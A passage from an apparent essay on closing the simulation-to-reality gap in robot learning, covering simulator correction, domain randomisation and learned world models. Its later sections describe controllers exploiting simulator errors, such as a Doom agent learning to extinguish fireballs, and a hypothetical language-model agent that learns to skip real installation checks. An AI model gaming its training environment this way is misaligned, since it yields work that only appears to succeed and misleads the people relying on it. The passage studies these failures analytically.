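The random walk performed about the same in simulation and reality. Hasselmann and colleagues took this as evidence that the simulator was reasonably accurate and that selection caused the drops. This fits the calculation, since an unselected controller has no expected inflation. They also attributed Chocolate's smaller drop to its limited choice of controllers, because six ready-made behaviours and six rules for switching between them leave less room for exploits. But engineers wrote those behaviours, so Chocolate may also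 have benefited from their knowledge of what works on a robot.

Noise and random starting positions did not protect the neural networks. The real robots got stuck against one another and the walls, while the simulated ones slid past. Hasselmann and colleagues thought the simulator modelled this friction badly, which would be a shared error. They suspected another because the simulated robots were all identical, unlike the real ones. That error would be easy to randomise by giving each simulated robot slightly different sensors and motors in each trial. Friction is harder to randomise usefully, because varying its strength helps only if the simulator represents sticking and sliding roughly correctly.

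### Where the comparison with overfitting fails

A robot's next sensor reading depends on what the robot has just done, so its behaviour determines which of the simulator's errors affect it. By contrast, a program that labels photographs gets the same test photographs whatever answers it gives. In the swarm experiments, the differences between simulation and reality grew when the robots crowded together. The bad friction model constantly affected a controller that gathered the swarm in one place, but hardly affected one that kept the robots apart.

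This makes the random-walk result harder to interpret. The random-walk robots turned away from obstacles and spread out over the arena, so their performance may have stayed steady because they avoided the situations that the simulator got wrong. A fairer test of the selection effect would use unselected controllers that also crowd together. If their performance dropped too, selection could not be the whole explanation.

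The calculation at the start of this section has the same weakness, since it assigns each controller an error at random. A real controller can also run into new errors as it moves, as the ninety-degree turner did once it was slightly off its line. In a photograph test, by contrast, one wrong label does not make the next photograph harder.

A robot's behaviour can also reduce the effect of a simulator error. Carvalho and Nolfi's robots learned to correct disturbances during a trial, and Jakobi's walking robot lifted its feet, which avoided physics that the simulator modelled poorly.

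Correcting the simulator is not straightforward, because the robot's behaviour determines which errors matter. Hasselmann and colleagues warned that changes based on the failures of particular controllers might not help with other methods or tasks. A better friction model would help controllers that push robots against walls, but controllers evolved later may keep robots in situations that nobody has measured.

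## Using a few real trials to find where a simulator is wrong

A robot's behaviour determines which simulator errors affect it, so one way to find those errors is to run a few evolved controllers on the real robot and see where the simulator's predictions fail. These trials can expose errors that randomisation misses because the designer didn't think to vary the relevant features.

Researchers have used a few real trials to correct the simulator, to steer evolution away from behaviour the simulator predicts badly, and to penalise controllers that do things only the simulator allows.

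### Evolving the simulator

Josh Bongard and Hod Lipson put into practice Brooks's suggestion of evolving the simulator as well as the controller. Their *estimation-exploration algorithm* alternates between two searches. The exploration phase evolves controllers in the current simulator, then runs the best one once on the robot and records its sensor readings. The estimation phase evolves a population of simulators, scoring each on how closely it reproduces the readings from every real trial so far when the simulated robot runs the controller used in that trial. A simulator therefore cannot score well by matching only the latest trial. The next exploration phase uses the best simulator.

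Bongard and Lipson (2004), in *Automated Robot Function Recovery after Unanticipated Failure or Environmental Change*, used the algorithm to diagnose damage to a four-legged robot. They first scored each simulator by how closely the distance travelled by the simulated robot matched that of the real one. This worked poorly because two robots with almost the same damage can move quite differently. In one example, readings from robots with a motor weakened by 10 per cent and by 20 per cent stayed close for about 250 time steps and then drifted apart. Those from a robot with an unrelated fault diverged after about 50 steps. Bongard and Lipson therefore compared only the first 20 steps of the sensor records, where similar robots still behave alike.

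They tried 13 situations, such as a lost leg, a jammed joint and a floor tilted by 30 degrees. The "physical" robot in all these tests was a second simulation, as a footnote to the paper explains. In most cases, four trials on the damaged robot were enough to restore its ability to walk. In an earlier run, they had simply continued evolving controllers on the damaged robot, and 3,550 trials had restored only 80 per cent of its performance.

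*Nonlinear System Identification Using Coevolution of Models and Tests* (Bongard and Lipson, 2005) applied the algorithm to transfer. The target was again a simulated four-legged robot. It differed from the initial simulator in the masses of its nine body parts and the time lags of its eight sensors, so each candidate simulator was a list of 17 numbers. Both phases used populations of 100 for 30 generations, and the cycle ran 20 times.

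Over 50 runs, the first controller carried the target robot only about half as far as it carried the simulated one. After about five cycles, the difference was no longer statistically significant. In one run that Bongard and Lipson picked at random, the first controller made the target robot move aimlessly and get nowhere, while the twentieth made both robots hop forward about 6.5 metres.

The evolved simulators had nearly all the time lags right but still had many of the masses wrong, because the sensor data reflect the sensors' delays directly but a leg's mass only indirectly. Some errors can't be detected from a trial at all, such as a wrong delay for the touch sensor on a heavy leg that drags along the ground throughout, because that sensor is always on.

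Lipson, Bongard and colleagues (2006) remarked in *Evolutionary Robotics for Legged Machines* that the evolved simulators were accurate mainly about what mattered for the task. Such a simulator resembles a minimal simulation, except that data from the robot determine which features it gets right. The designer still has to decide which features the algorithm may change. In the 2005 experiment, these were exactly the features in which the two robots differed, so one of the possible simulators matched the target perfectly. Chen and colleagues made the same favourable assumption about randomised simulators.

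### A robot that worked out its own shape

By 2006 the Cornell group had the algorithm running on a physical robot with four legs and eight motorised joints. This time the program started without a description of how the robot's parts were connected and had to infer the connections from two sensors that measured the tilt of the body.

The program also kept 15 candidate models of the robot and chose each trial by searching for the action on which their predictions differed most. In the 2005 experiment, each trial had used the best walker so far.

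For example, suppose a wheeled robot curves to the right when it should go straight. Its left wheel may be 4 per cent too fast, or its right wheel 4 per cent too slow. Repeating the straight drive will not distinguish these explanations, because both predict nearly the same curve. Running only the left wheel will, because they predict different speeds for it.

The group ran 30 experiments of 16 physical actions each with this method, and 30 more with each of two methods that chose actions at random. The program found the correct arrangement of parts in 13 of the 30 experiments when it chose informative actions, compared with 7 and 8 for the random methods. Differences of this size could be due to chance. The results were clearer in a later test, in which the experimenters shortened one leg and the program estimated its new length. The average error was 2.2 cm when the program chose informative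 actions, compared with 5.6 and 4.6 cm for the random methods.

Thirty gaits evolved in the best model then moved the real robot forward fairly consistently, although not always as far as predicted. The group attributed the remaining differences mostly to friction and to postures from which the robot could tip either way. This transfer took more than the 16 physical actions of a single experiment. The model came from the experiment, out of 30, whose candidate models agreed with one another most, and the 30 experiments used 480 actions in total. A robot that ran only one experiment would have had the wrong body plan more often than not.

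### Back to Reality and simulator tuning

The Cornell algorithm needs detailed sensor records, but a Chilean method called Back to Reality corrects the simulator using only the controllers' scores. In *Combining simulation and reality in evolutionary robotics*, Zagal Montealegre (2007) objected that designers usually build simulators arbitrarily and in advance, instead of letting them develop from the robot's contact with the world. He and Javier Ruiz-del-Solar combined three searches in one procedure. One improves the controller in simulation, another improves it on the real robot, and the third adjusts the simulator to reduce the difference between the controllers' scores in the two settings.

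According to Buckingham and Bongard (2017), in *Physical Scaffolding Accelerates the Evolution of Robot Behavior*, this method produced gaits more than twice as fast as one developed by hand. The comparison shows that the method was useful, but not how much it improved on controllers evolved in an uncorrected simulator.

A score is easy to measure but gives little information about what is wrong with the simulator. If a real robot walks 2 metres and a simulated one slides 2 metres, their scores match and the error goes uncorrected. Bongard and Lipson had stopped comparing distances for a related reason. Back to Reality is partly protected against such accidental matches because it compares many controllers, and a simulator that matches reality by accident on one will probably be wrong about others.

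Adjusting a simulator's settings cannot correct wrong equations. In *Traversing the Reality Gap via Simulator Tuning*, Collins, Brown and colleagues (2020) optimised the settings of several physics engines (the programs that calculate how simulated objects move) to match recordings of real motion. Tuning narrowed the gap, but different engines were still better at different tasks, which suggests that each had errors its settings could not remove.

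### Predicting which behaviour will transfer

In their *transferability approach*, Koos, Mouret and Doncieux (2013) left the simulator unchanged and tried to learn where it could be trusted. The approach runs a few controllers both in simulation and on the robot and measures how far each controller's two behaviours diverge. It then fits a statistical model that predicts the divergence for controllers that have never run on the robot. As Stanton points out, the model bases its predictions on descriptions of behaviour. This makes sense because two quite different neural networks can produce the same gait, and the simulator's errors depend on the gait.

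Evolution then selects controllers for both a high score in simulation and a low predicted divergence. Occasionally another controller runs on the robot, and the program updates its predictions.

The two goals stay separate instead of being added into one score. The table shows how this works with three invented gaits.

| Gait | Distance in simulation | Predicted divergence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 cm | 60 cm |
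| B | 80 cm | 10 cm |
| C | 70 cm | 20 cm |

Gait B is better than gait C on both measures, so the program can discard C. Gait A is faster than B but much less trustworthy, so the program keeps both and continues to breed from them. Subtracting the divergence from the distance would have required deciding in advance how many centimetres of predicted distance should offset one centimetre of divergence. Keeping the whole range of compromises lets the experimenter decide at the end, after seeing how much speed or trustworthiness each one gives up.

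Koos and colleagues tried the approach on a navigation task with an e-puck and on a four-legged walking robot with eight joints. In both cases, they needed only about ten experiments on the real robot to obtain effective controllers that transferred well. Buckingham and Bongard note that the results suggest a conflict between scoring well in simulation and transferring well. The controllers with the highest simulated scores tended to transfer badly, as one would expect if evolution exploits the simulator's errors.

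An important advantage is that nobody has to list the simulator's possible errors. If the simulated feet grip the floor too well, gaits that depend on grip will behave differently on the real robot, and the model will learn to predict that similar gaits will transfer poorly, without representing friction. The disadvantage is that the simulator never improves. If the best real gait involves hopping and the simulator handles landings badly, evolution will avoid hopping and produce a slower gait. The Cornell algorithm might have corrected the landings if the designer had let it change the relevant settings.

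Ten comparisons are also very little data for a model that has to predict divergence for thousands of controllers. Its predictions will contain errors, and selection for low predicted divergence will favour controllers whose divergence the model underestimates. Evolution can therefore exploit the model's errors much as it exploits a simulator's. Further real trials reduce this risk, especially if they test the controllers that evolution currently favours.

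Cully and colleagues used a related idea for damaged robots. As Buckingham and Bongard describe it, a simulator first produces a large map of different behaviours that work well, each with low confidence because none has run on the robot. When the robot is damaged, it tries promising behaviours from the map and uses each result to decide what to try next. This can work even if the simulator is badly wrong about the damaged robot, as long as at least one behaviour in the map still works.

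### Was the comparison with noise fair?

Koos and colleagues compared their approach with a noise-based method inspired by Jakobi's. Ten real trials might well be more useful than added noise, but minimal simulation also requires the designer to start by choosing a base set. Adding noise to the sensors and motors of an existing simulator skips that choice and leaves many implementation aspects fixed, such as how the program calculates contact between a foot and the floor.

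Walking is a particularly awkward test, because Jakobi's own walking simulator relied on a well-designed score instead of added random variation. A fair counterpart for the eight-joint robot would have been a new simulator with a similarly designed score, rather than a noisy version of a standard simulator.

Duarte and colleagues list both Jakobi's earlier memory experiment and the navigation work of Koos and colleagues among studies that used a single, fairly small T-shaped maze with a real robot. Jakobi's controller made no wrong turns in his maze. The robots were different, so the results are not directly comparable. But if a noise-based method did badly in such a maze, it would more likely be because it was a weak version of minimal simulation than because minimal simulation fails there.

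The two methods also had different resources. The transferability approach used about ten real trials. Someone building a minimal simulation could also have used ten, to measure the wheels or look for an implementation aspect they had missed. However, minimal simulation takes a skilled designer's time, which the transferability approach largely saves. Any advantage the transferability approach has over the noise-based method is good evidence against just adding noise to a simulator, but much weaker evidence against Jakobi's full procedure.

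### Penalising what only the simulator allows

Eysenbach, Chaudhari and colleagues (2020), in *Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, moved the correction into the score. In their version of reinforcement learning, the program gets a smaller reward whenever a simulated action has a result that would be unlikely in reality. The correction is

Δr = log p_real(s′ | s, a) − log p_sim(s′ | s, a)

where s is the robot's situation, a is its action and s′ is the situation that follows. The two terms are the logarithms of the probability of that result in reality and in the simulator.

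Eysenbach (2020), in *Maintaining the illusion of reality*, gives the example of a real room with an obstacle that the simulator lacks. If a simulated robot gets through that spot 90 per cent of the time and a real one 1 per cent of the time, the correction for getting through is log(0.01/0.9), or about −4.5 using natural logarithms. This penalty makes the robot go round the spot, even though the simulator still has no obstacle there. Where the simulator and reality agree, the correction is zero.

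Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, and learning them would require learning a full model of the robot's physics. The method needs only two classifiers, programs that estimate whether a recorded step came from the simulator or from reality. One uses the situation, the action and the result, and the other uses only the situation and the action.

The second classifier corrects for the program having much more simulated data than real data. Suppose only one in ten of the recorded steps at the obstacle is real. From the situation and action alone, the odds that a step is real are 1 to 9. If the robot got through, they fall to 1 to 810. Dividing the second odds by the first gives 1 to 90, which is the ratio of 0.01 to 0.9, so the shortage of real data cancels out and only the difference in physics remains.

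In tests with simulated robots, the "real" version was also a simulation, but with either a crippled joint or a new obstacle. Controllers trained without the correction did badly there. On three of the four tasks, controllers trained with the correction did as well as or better than those trained directly in the "real" version, using a tenth to a fifth as much experience from it.

Another test gave the simulator a feature that was easy to exploit. Whenever a humanoid started to fall, the simulator caught it and ended the trial, but the "real" version had no such safeguard. Controllers trained by the other methods fell almost immediately in the "real" version. The corrected controllers stayed upright for nearly the whole trial, because their training had penalized being caught, which happened only in the simulator.

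This has the same aim as randomising the implementation aspects, but the designer does not have to identify those aspects, because the classifiers detect the simulator's peculiarities from the data.

The method still depends on noise. Eysenbach says its main limitation is that the simulator must be sufficiently random, and suggests adding noise or combining several simulators. This is because a penalty can keep a robot away from events that happen only in the simulator, but can't prepare it for events that never happen there. In another of his examples, a car practises on a dry racetrack and then has to drive on an icy road. If the car never skids in practice, no penalty will teach the controller how to recover from a skid. None of these tests involved a physical robot either.

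### A chain of simulators

Buckingham and Bongard proposed correcting simulators in stages. Controllers would start in a fast, crude simulator and move through slower, more realistic ones to the physical robot. Data from each stage would be used to improve the one before, so most discrepancies would be found without a real trial.

In one study, robots evolved first in a crude simulator and then in a realistic one. With the same amount of computing, they performed better in the realistic simulator than robots that had evolved only there. This was true only when the task was hard enough and the robots' bodies evolved along with their controllers.

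The second condition suggests another way to deal with a simulator's errors. Suppose a crude simulator treats each leg of a walking robot as a single point of mass. A controller that relies on this may fail on a robot whose legs are heavier in some places than others, but work on one whose weight is evenly distributed. If the body can evolve too, selection can find a robot for which the simplification does little harm. This makes the robot more like the simulator, as well as improving the simulator in the usual way. It is possible only if the robot has not been built yet.

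Their experiment did not extend to a physical robot, so it shows that a crude simulator can save computing time but not that the chain closes the reality gap. Every simulator in a longer chain could share an error, which would appear only in the last step, on the physical robot.

### The price of a real trial

A few real trials take little time. In an experiment that Buckingham and Bongard cite, 500 evaluations on a four-legged AIBO robot took about 25 hours, or three minutes each. At that rate, ten trials would take half an hour.

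Risk is harder to reduce, because the first controller to run on the robot comes from the uncorrected simulator and is the most likely to do something unexpected. A Khepera will just bump into a wall, but a legged robot may fall and break. A damaged robot in a remote place may make the damage worse or run down its battery, which is why Bongard and Lipson wanted so few trials. Randomisation avoids this risk during evolution, although the finished controller eventually has to run on the robot too.

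Real trials are best at finding errors that appear often. An error that affects half of all trials has about a 0.1 per cent chance of not appearing in ten trials, while one that affects 5 per cent has about a 60 per cent chance. If a room has one shiny patch on the wall, the robot may never go near it in ten trials, and none of these methods will then detect its effect. Choosing informative actions, as the 2006 robot did, improves the chance of finding an error only if at least one candidate model can represent it.

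The trials also provide data from only one robot in one place. A simulator corrected on a laboratory's smooth floor may be more accurate there but no better on carpet. Randomising the friction could prepare a controller for both surfaces, provided the designer thinks to include carpet. Designers can also combine real trials with randomisation, as in the 2018 four-legged robot case from *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*. Collecting real data first can reveal an error the designer overlooked, so the random variation only has to cover what is still uncertain.

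## Randomised and learned simulators in later machine learning

Domain randomisation became popular in machine learning from 2017, twenty years after Jakobi published his theory. Researchers use it to train both controllers and programs that interpret camera images. *FADA* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, describes it as standard for walking and whole-body control.

### Who cites Jakobi

Three well-known early papers came from OpenAI: *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017), *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) and *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019). None of them cites Jakobi. Tobin and colleagues named precedents that were only a few years old, such as work on a drone that learned to avoid collisions from rendered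 images of varied rooms.

Seven months later, *Domain Randomization and Generative Models for Robotic Grasping* (2017), also led by Tobin, dated the idea to "at least 1997" and credited Jakobi. His hypothesis, which the paper summarises well, was that a simulator should completely randomise whatever has no basis in reality and slightly randomise whatever does. The order of the two papers suggests that Tobin's group developed the technique before learning of Jakobi's work.

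By 2021 the early history of domain randomisation was better known. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) credited Brooks with identifying many of the field's problems and rejected the common belief that domain randomisation arose with deep learning. They called the 1995 Khepera study arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot, but that study itself reviewed earlier attempts.

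They also wrote that recent methods differ from early ones mainly by changing the simulator's own parameters. This is true of the 1995 study but not of Jakobi's later simulators, which varied things like corridor widths and wheel speeds. Later researchers have credited Jakobi, but there is little evidence that they got the technique from him.

### The two methods compared

| | Minimal simulation | Domain randomisation |
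|---|---|---|
| What the simulator models | Only the base set, in a program written for one behaviour | Whatever a general-purpose physics engine or image renderer models |
| What changes between trials | Everything made up, drastically, and the base set, modestly | Mostly masses, friction, delays, noise, lighting and textures |
| How the designer sets the ranges | From the likely error in the base set, with no formula for the rest | By hand, by automatic widening, or by fitting them to real data |
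| What the controller should do | Ignore what is made up and tolerate errors in the rest | Tolerate the variation, or detect the current settings and adapt |

The biggest difference is how much the simulator models. Jakobi's programs were short enough that he could check whether each feature belonged to the base set. A physics engine comes with thousands of features that other people chose, including how it calculates contact and friction. Muratore and colleagues report that controllers moved between two engines, Vortex and Bullet, were subject to noticeably different physics. Randomising masses and friction within one engine does not change that engine's peculiarities from trial to trial.

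But a general engine saves the designer a lot of work, and it can simulate tasks for which nobody knows a sufficient base set, such as handling a Rubik's cube.

Most researchers redraw the physical settings once per trial, a choice that Muratore and colleagues say is made without a rigorous justification. Jakobi's argument provides part of one, because if a real robot's wheel runs slightly too fast, it does so for the whole trial. Redrawing the settings at every step can also make simulated objects move for reasons unrelated to physics. If a program kept changing the sizes of stacked cubes, for example, the cubes would repeatedly separate or overlap, and the stack would shift.

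### Random textures

Tobin and colleagues trained a neural network to locate an object on a table from a single camera image. This task is easier than control in one respect, because the network's outputs do not affect its later inputs.

For every training image, the program gave the objects, table, floor, background and robot new textures, each a plain colour, a gradient or a two-coloured check. It also changed the lights and added up to ten other objects. The camera's position varied much less, staying within a 10 by 5 by 10 cm box around the real camera's approximate position.

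This is close to Jakobi's division, although the team did not use his terms. The textures were made up, so they could vary freely, while the camera's position was roughly known and needed to vary only within a small range. The network could not use colour, so it had to rely on size and shape.

The average error was about 1.5 cm on 480 real photographs, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images. A robot arm using two of the trained networks picked up the right object in 38 of 40 trials.

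Tobin and colleagues also removed parts of the variation one at a time. Accuracy fell sharply when they used fewer than 1,000 textures. Without other objects in the training images, the error in cluttered scenes rose from 1.8 to 7.2 cm. Random noise in the images hardly mattered. For an object on its own, the error was 1.3 cm with the noise and 1.4 cm without it. For this task, at least, accuracy depended mainly on variation from one image to the next. The Sussex experiments had never separated these effects.

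A network that copes with thousands of arbitrary textures has probably learned to ignore texture, as Jakobi's explanation would predict, so it doesn't matter whether the real texture was among them. This fits better than the explanation from Tobin and colleagues that, with enough variation, "the real world may appear to the model as just another variation". Few real tables and floors look like random gradients and checks, so the real scene was probably outside the training range.

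### Random physics

Peng and colleagues randomised the physics of a simulation in which a robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. The program redrew up to 95 settings during training. The mass of each part of the arm ranged from a quarter of its normal value to four times that value, and the puck's friction coefficient ranged from 0.1 to 5. The team did little calibration, and the real and simulated arms moved quite differently when given the same commands.

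They also trained controllers without randomisation, as Muratore and colleagues did two years later. A controller without memory succeeded in 8 of 12 real trials when trained with randomised physics, and failed in all 10 when trained without it. A controller with memory did better still. The table shows how it performed on the real arm when the team left out one kind of variation during training.

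| Training of the controller with memory | Real success | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Everything randomised | 89 per cent | 28 |
| Masses of the arm's parts fixed | 64 per cent | 22 |
| Puck friction fixed | 48 per cent | 27 |
| Time between actions fixed | 29 per cent | 17 |
| No sensor noise | 25 per cent | 12 |

Actions were normally 40 milliseconds apart, and the randomised version added a delay that averaged between 1 and 8 milliseconds, depending on the trial. Although the trials were few, leaving out this small irregularity did more harm than holding the friction constant. The Sussex group had disguised its simulator's regular clock for the same reason in 1992.

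The delay changed at every step, and its average changed from trial to trial. A controller therefore could not depend on a particular amount of irregularity the way the 1995 light seeker had depended on strong noise.

### Ranges that widen automatically

Akkaya and colleagues had the training program adjust the amount of variation, in a method they called automatic domain randomisation. Training starts in a single simulator calibrated to the real robot. Each simulator setting has a lower and an upper limit, which are equal at first. From time to time the program holds one setting at one of its limits, draws the others at random and records how well the controller performs. If the average performance over several such tests is above a threshold, the program moves that limit outwards, and if it is below a second, lower threshold, the program moves the limit back in.

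The robot was a five-fingered hand. In the simpler of two tasks, it had to turn a block to one orientation after another, up to 50 times, without dropping it. These are the average numbers of successful turns.

| Ranges | In simulation | On the real hand |
|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The two controllers with equal training time scored about the same in simulation, but on the physical hand the one trained with automatic widening did five times as well as the one trained with manually set ranges. However, the manual ranges were out of date. The team had tuned them for an earlier version of the hand and simulator, on which a controller had averaged 18.8. The same controller scored only 4.0 when they retested it on the rebuilt equipment. The experiment shows that automatic widening saved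 months of retuning, but not that well-tuned ranges would have done worse.

The other task was to solve a Rubik's cube. Ordinary software worked out the moves, and the hand had to carry them out. The best controller had trained for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. It completed a full 43-step sequence in 2 of 10 attempts with a cube that contained sensors, and in none when it had to rely on cameras alone.

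The clearest evidence for randomisation came from tests on camera images. A network trained without it estimated the cube's orientation with an error of about 4 degrees in simulated images and 129 degrees in real ones. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees, respectively.

Akkaya and colleagues also found that the controller learned about its surroundings during a trial. Its first turn of the cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, and it slowed down again when the researchers erased its memory. A separate program used the controller's internal state to classify the cube as larger or smaller than average, and was correct more than 80 per cent of the time.

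They had expected this, arguing that if the range of simulators is wide enough, a network of limited size cannot memorise a separate solution for each and has to learn a general way of adapting. Jakobi had relied on variation in a similar way. But automatic widening only sets how far each setting varies. Someone still has to choose which settings to vary, and a false detail they leave out stays fixed however well the controller does.

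### How designers set the ranges now

The survey *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* reports that randomisation ranges "stay largely empirical" in late 2026. For humanoid robots, *CrossBFM* (2026) varies foot friction from 0.3 to 1.2, motor strength by up to 20 per cent either way, and pelvis mass by up to 3 kg either way, and applies a shove every one to three seconds. The friction range is far narrower than the one Peng and colleagues used for their puck.

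Wide ranges tend to produce overcautious controllers. A robot that has to stay upright on every floor from ice to rubber may take short, slow steps on all of them. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026) compared three sets of ranges by how far a humanoid's forward speed differed from the commanded speed. The error was 0.35 metres per second with narrow ranges, 0.27 with wide ones and 0.20 with an intermediate set. The researchers had tuned the intermediate set for this robot, so it was likely to do best. The more interesting result is that the narrow ranges did worst, as Grefenstette and colleagues would have predicted in 1990. Sideways movement and turning hardly differed between the three sets.

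A range that includes the true value helps little if the random draws rarely land near it. Chen and colleagues' theory implied this, and *Physical AI* (2026) makes the same point.

Designers also differ on how many settings to vary. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) varied fewer settings over wider ranges than a comparable project, because this made tuning easier. The team found no clear benefit from randomising the strength of the motors' responses, but Peng and colleagues found that every setting they tested mattered, so findings from one robot do not reliably apply to another.

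Sometimes tests on the real robot reveal what the list has left out. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes a humanoid that walked well in simulation with stiff ankles. On real ground it often stumbled when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. The team then made the simulated floor uneven, with a random height every 10 cm. They had to see the stumble to know that this change was needed, but they did not have to model it in detail.

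*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends improving the model before randomising, as researchers did with the four-legged robot in 2018. It also warns against impossible combinations of values, which can teach a controller to ignore relationships that hold on the real robot. Other methods use real data to set the ranges. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* describes one that adjusts the ranges until simulated movements match recorded ones, and another that uses the scores from a few real trials. It also reports that some researchers now have language models write the ranges.

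The order of training also matters. *Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large randomisation ranges can stop a controller from learning at all, so its program widens them gradually once the controller succeeds often enough. *HuMBLE* starts training on flat ground so that the robot first learns to move in the intended style.

Many recent comparisons are run only in simulation. In *VLK* (2026), a simulated humanoid that used a camera completed its walk in 41 per cent of trials after training without visual variation. That rose to 48 per cent with varied camera positions, 87 per cent with varied lighting and 90 per cent with both. In *GzDRL* (2026), a controller that balanced a pole on a drone scored 643 after randomised training and 440 without it, on 1,000 trials with randomised physics. These tests varied much the same things as the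 randomised training, so the large gains measure how well a controller handles differences that its designers already knew about.

*Physical AI* discusses controllers trained on a mixture of simulated and real data. The best of them can tell simulated inputs from real ones, and a modest visual difference between the two sources helps, even though the usual aim is to make them look alike. This is plausibly because a controller trained on both can learn what to do in each. Jakobi's controllers trained only in simulation, so relying on anything that worked only there could make them fail on a real robot.

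### An agent that trained in its own dream

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, replaced the hand-written simulator with one that a neural network learned from recordings. They did not cite Jakobi either, but they too evolved their controller, found that it exploited the simulator, and used randomness to counter this.

The task came from a version of the video game Doom. Monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player must dodge them by moving left or right. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, or about a minute. The task counts as solved if the average score over 100 games exceeds 750.

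Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played with random moves. They used the recordings to train one network to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and another to predict the next 64 numbers from the current ones and the player's move. The second network also predicted whether the player would die. These predictions made a playable imitation of the game, which they called a dream.

The controller was much smaller, with 1,088 connection weights. It evolved entirely inside the learned simulator, in a population of 64, with each fitness score averaged over 16 trials. It played the actual game only afterwards.

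In early runs, the controller exploited the learned simulator by moving so that, in some trials, the monsters never fired. If a fireball began to form anyway, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. No player can do this in the actual game.

Ha and Schmidhuber gave two reasons why the controller could exploit the learned simulator. First, the simulator was only approximate, and the controller could reach situations that the recordings of random play had not covered, where the predictions were often wrong. Second, the controller received the prediction network's internal memory as input, like a player who can read the variables inside the game's software. This made it easier for the controller to find moves that disturbed the predictions to its advantage.

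Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the dream less predictable. The prediction network gives a weighted mixture of possible next pictures, such as one where a monster fires and one where it doesn't, and the program picks one at random. Raising a setting called the *temperature* makes the program pick unlikely outcomes more often, while at a low temperature it nearly always picks the most likely one. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested them over 100 actual games. The table gives the average scores and their spread.

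| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the actual game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random moves scored 210 in the actual game, slightly more than the two controllers with nearly perfect scores in the dream. At a temperature of 1.15, the dream was harder than the game, and the controller scored higher in the game than it had in training, beating the previous best of 820. At 1.30, the dream was so difficult that the average score fell again, though the controller played more consistently.

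Raising the temperature had two effects that the table does not separate. It made the monsters fire, and it made their fireballs harder for the controller to put out. At a temperature of 0.10 the monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, because firing was never the most likely next event. With no fireballs, the controller had no need to cheat by putting them out and could not learn to dodge them. Ha and Schmidhuber do not report how often controllers put out fireballs at each temperature, so the scores show that transfer improved but not how much of the improvement came from less cheating.

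The dream score is also useless for choosing the temperature, since it was highest where transfer was worst. Only testing the controllers in the actual game showed that 1.15 was best. This was easy with a video game, but would have required many trials on a robot.

In Jakobi's terms, temperature is closer to the 1995 experiment with double noise than to the radical envelope, because the amount of randomness was the same in every trial. It probably worked here because putting out a fireball takes a series of favourable predictions, and random jumps interrupt the series. A controller that depended on a temperature of 1.15 could still have evolved, just as the light seeker evolved to depend on double noise.

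*Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) came closer to Jakobi's later method. It aimed for a controller that works in many different versions of a learned simulator, in the hope that the controller would also work in the real environment.

### Newer world models and their exploits

Controllers still exploit learned simulators, which researchers call world models. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if one controller scores higher than another in the model but lower in the true environment. An example is a learned version of Doom in which putting out fireballs scores higher than dodging them.

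The paper proves that a wrongly ranked pair of controllers is essentially unavoidable when the set of possible controllers is large, but not that training will find one. It also derives a safe horizon, a limit on how far ahead one can plan in the model and still avoid a relaxed form of exploitation. Small errors have less time to build up in a short prediction.

The problem has already appeared in robotics. *HaWMPO* (2026) deals with large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. When such a controller trains in a world model, the model may predict impossible events, and the controller can then learn from false rewards. *HaWMPO* trains another network to estimate how unreliable each predicted sequence is, and gives the unreliable ones less influence on training. As with the transferability approach of Koos and colleagues, the controller may learn to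 exploit errors in the estimates.

Searching for a world model's errors can also go wrong. *PROWL* (2026) trained an adversary to play a game in ways that the world model predicted badly, so that the model could learn from its mistakes. When its behaviour was only weakly constrained, the adversary swung the camera back and forth about twice as fast as the better-behaved versions did. Rapid swings are hard to predict, but learning to predict them did little to improve the model's predictions of the rest of the game. A stronger penalty for departing from ordinary play suppressed the swinging. The Cornell group's robot had avoided this problem by choosing actions on which its candidate models disagreed.

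World models now also serve as test environments. The one in *DreamTest* (2026) predicts whether a trained agent would fail from a given starting configuration. This can find failures with little computation, but trying more configurations will not reveal a failure that the model cannot represent.

### Simulated computers for language-model agents

A language model acting as an agent may run commands, edit files and use websites. Practising on a real computer is slow and sometimes risky, so some developers replace the computer with another language model, called a world model. *False Prophets* (2026) describes two such systems, Code World Model and Qwen-AgentWorld (June 2026). When the agent types a command, the world model predicts the terminal's output from that command and everything before it.

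This could resemble the Doom experiment. Suppose the simulated terminal usually reports that a program installed correctly, because installation succeeded in most of the recordings. An agent trained there gains nothing by checking, and may skip the check on a real computer where the installation has failed. Randomly making some installations fail would remove that shortcut, but not other flaws an agent could exploit, such as a simulated file whose contents change because the world model did not keep them consistent. There is no list of a language model's errors to randomise, as there is of a physics engine's settings.

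Developers also test agents on real computers set up to resemble something else, such as a fictional company's network. The commands really run, and only the situation is made up. Some of the best evidence on how agents behave in these settings comes from tests that went wrong in 2026.

### Where the parallel breaks

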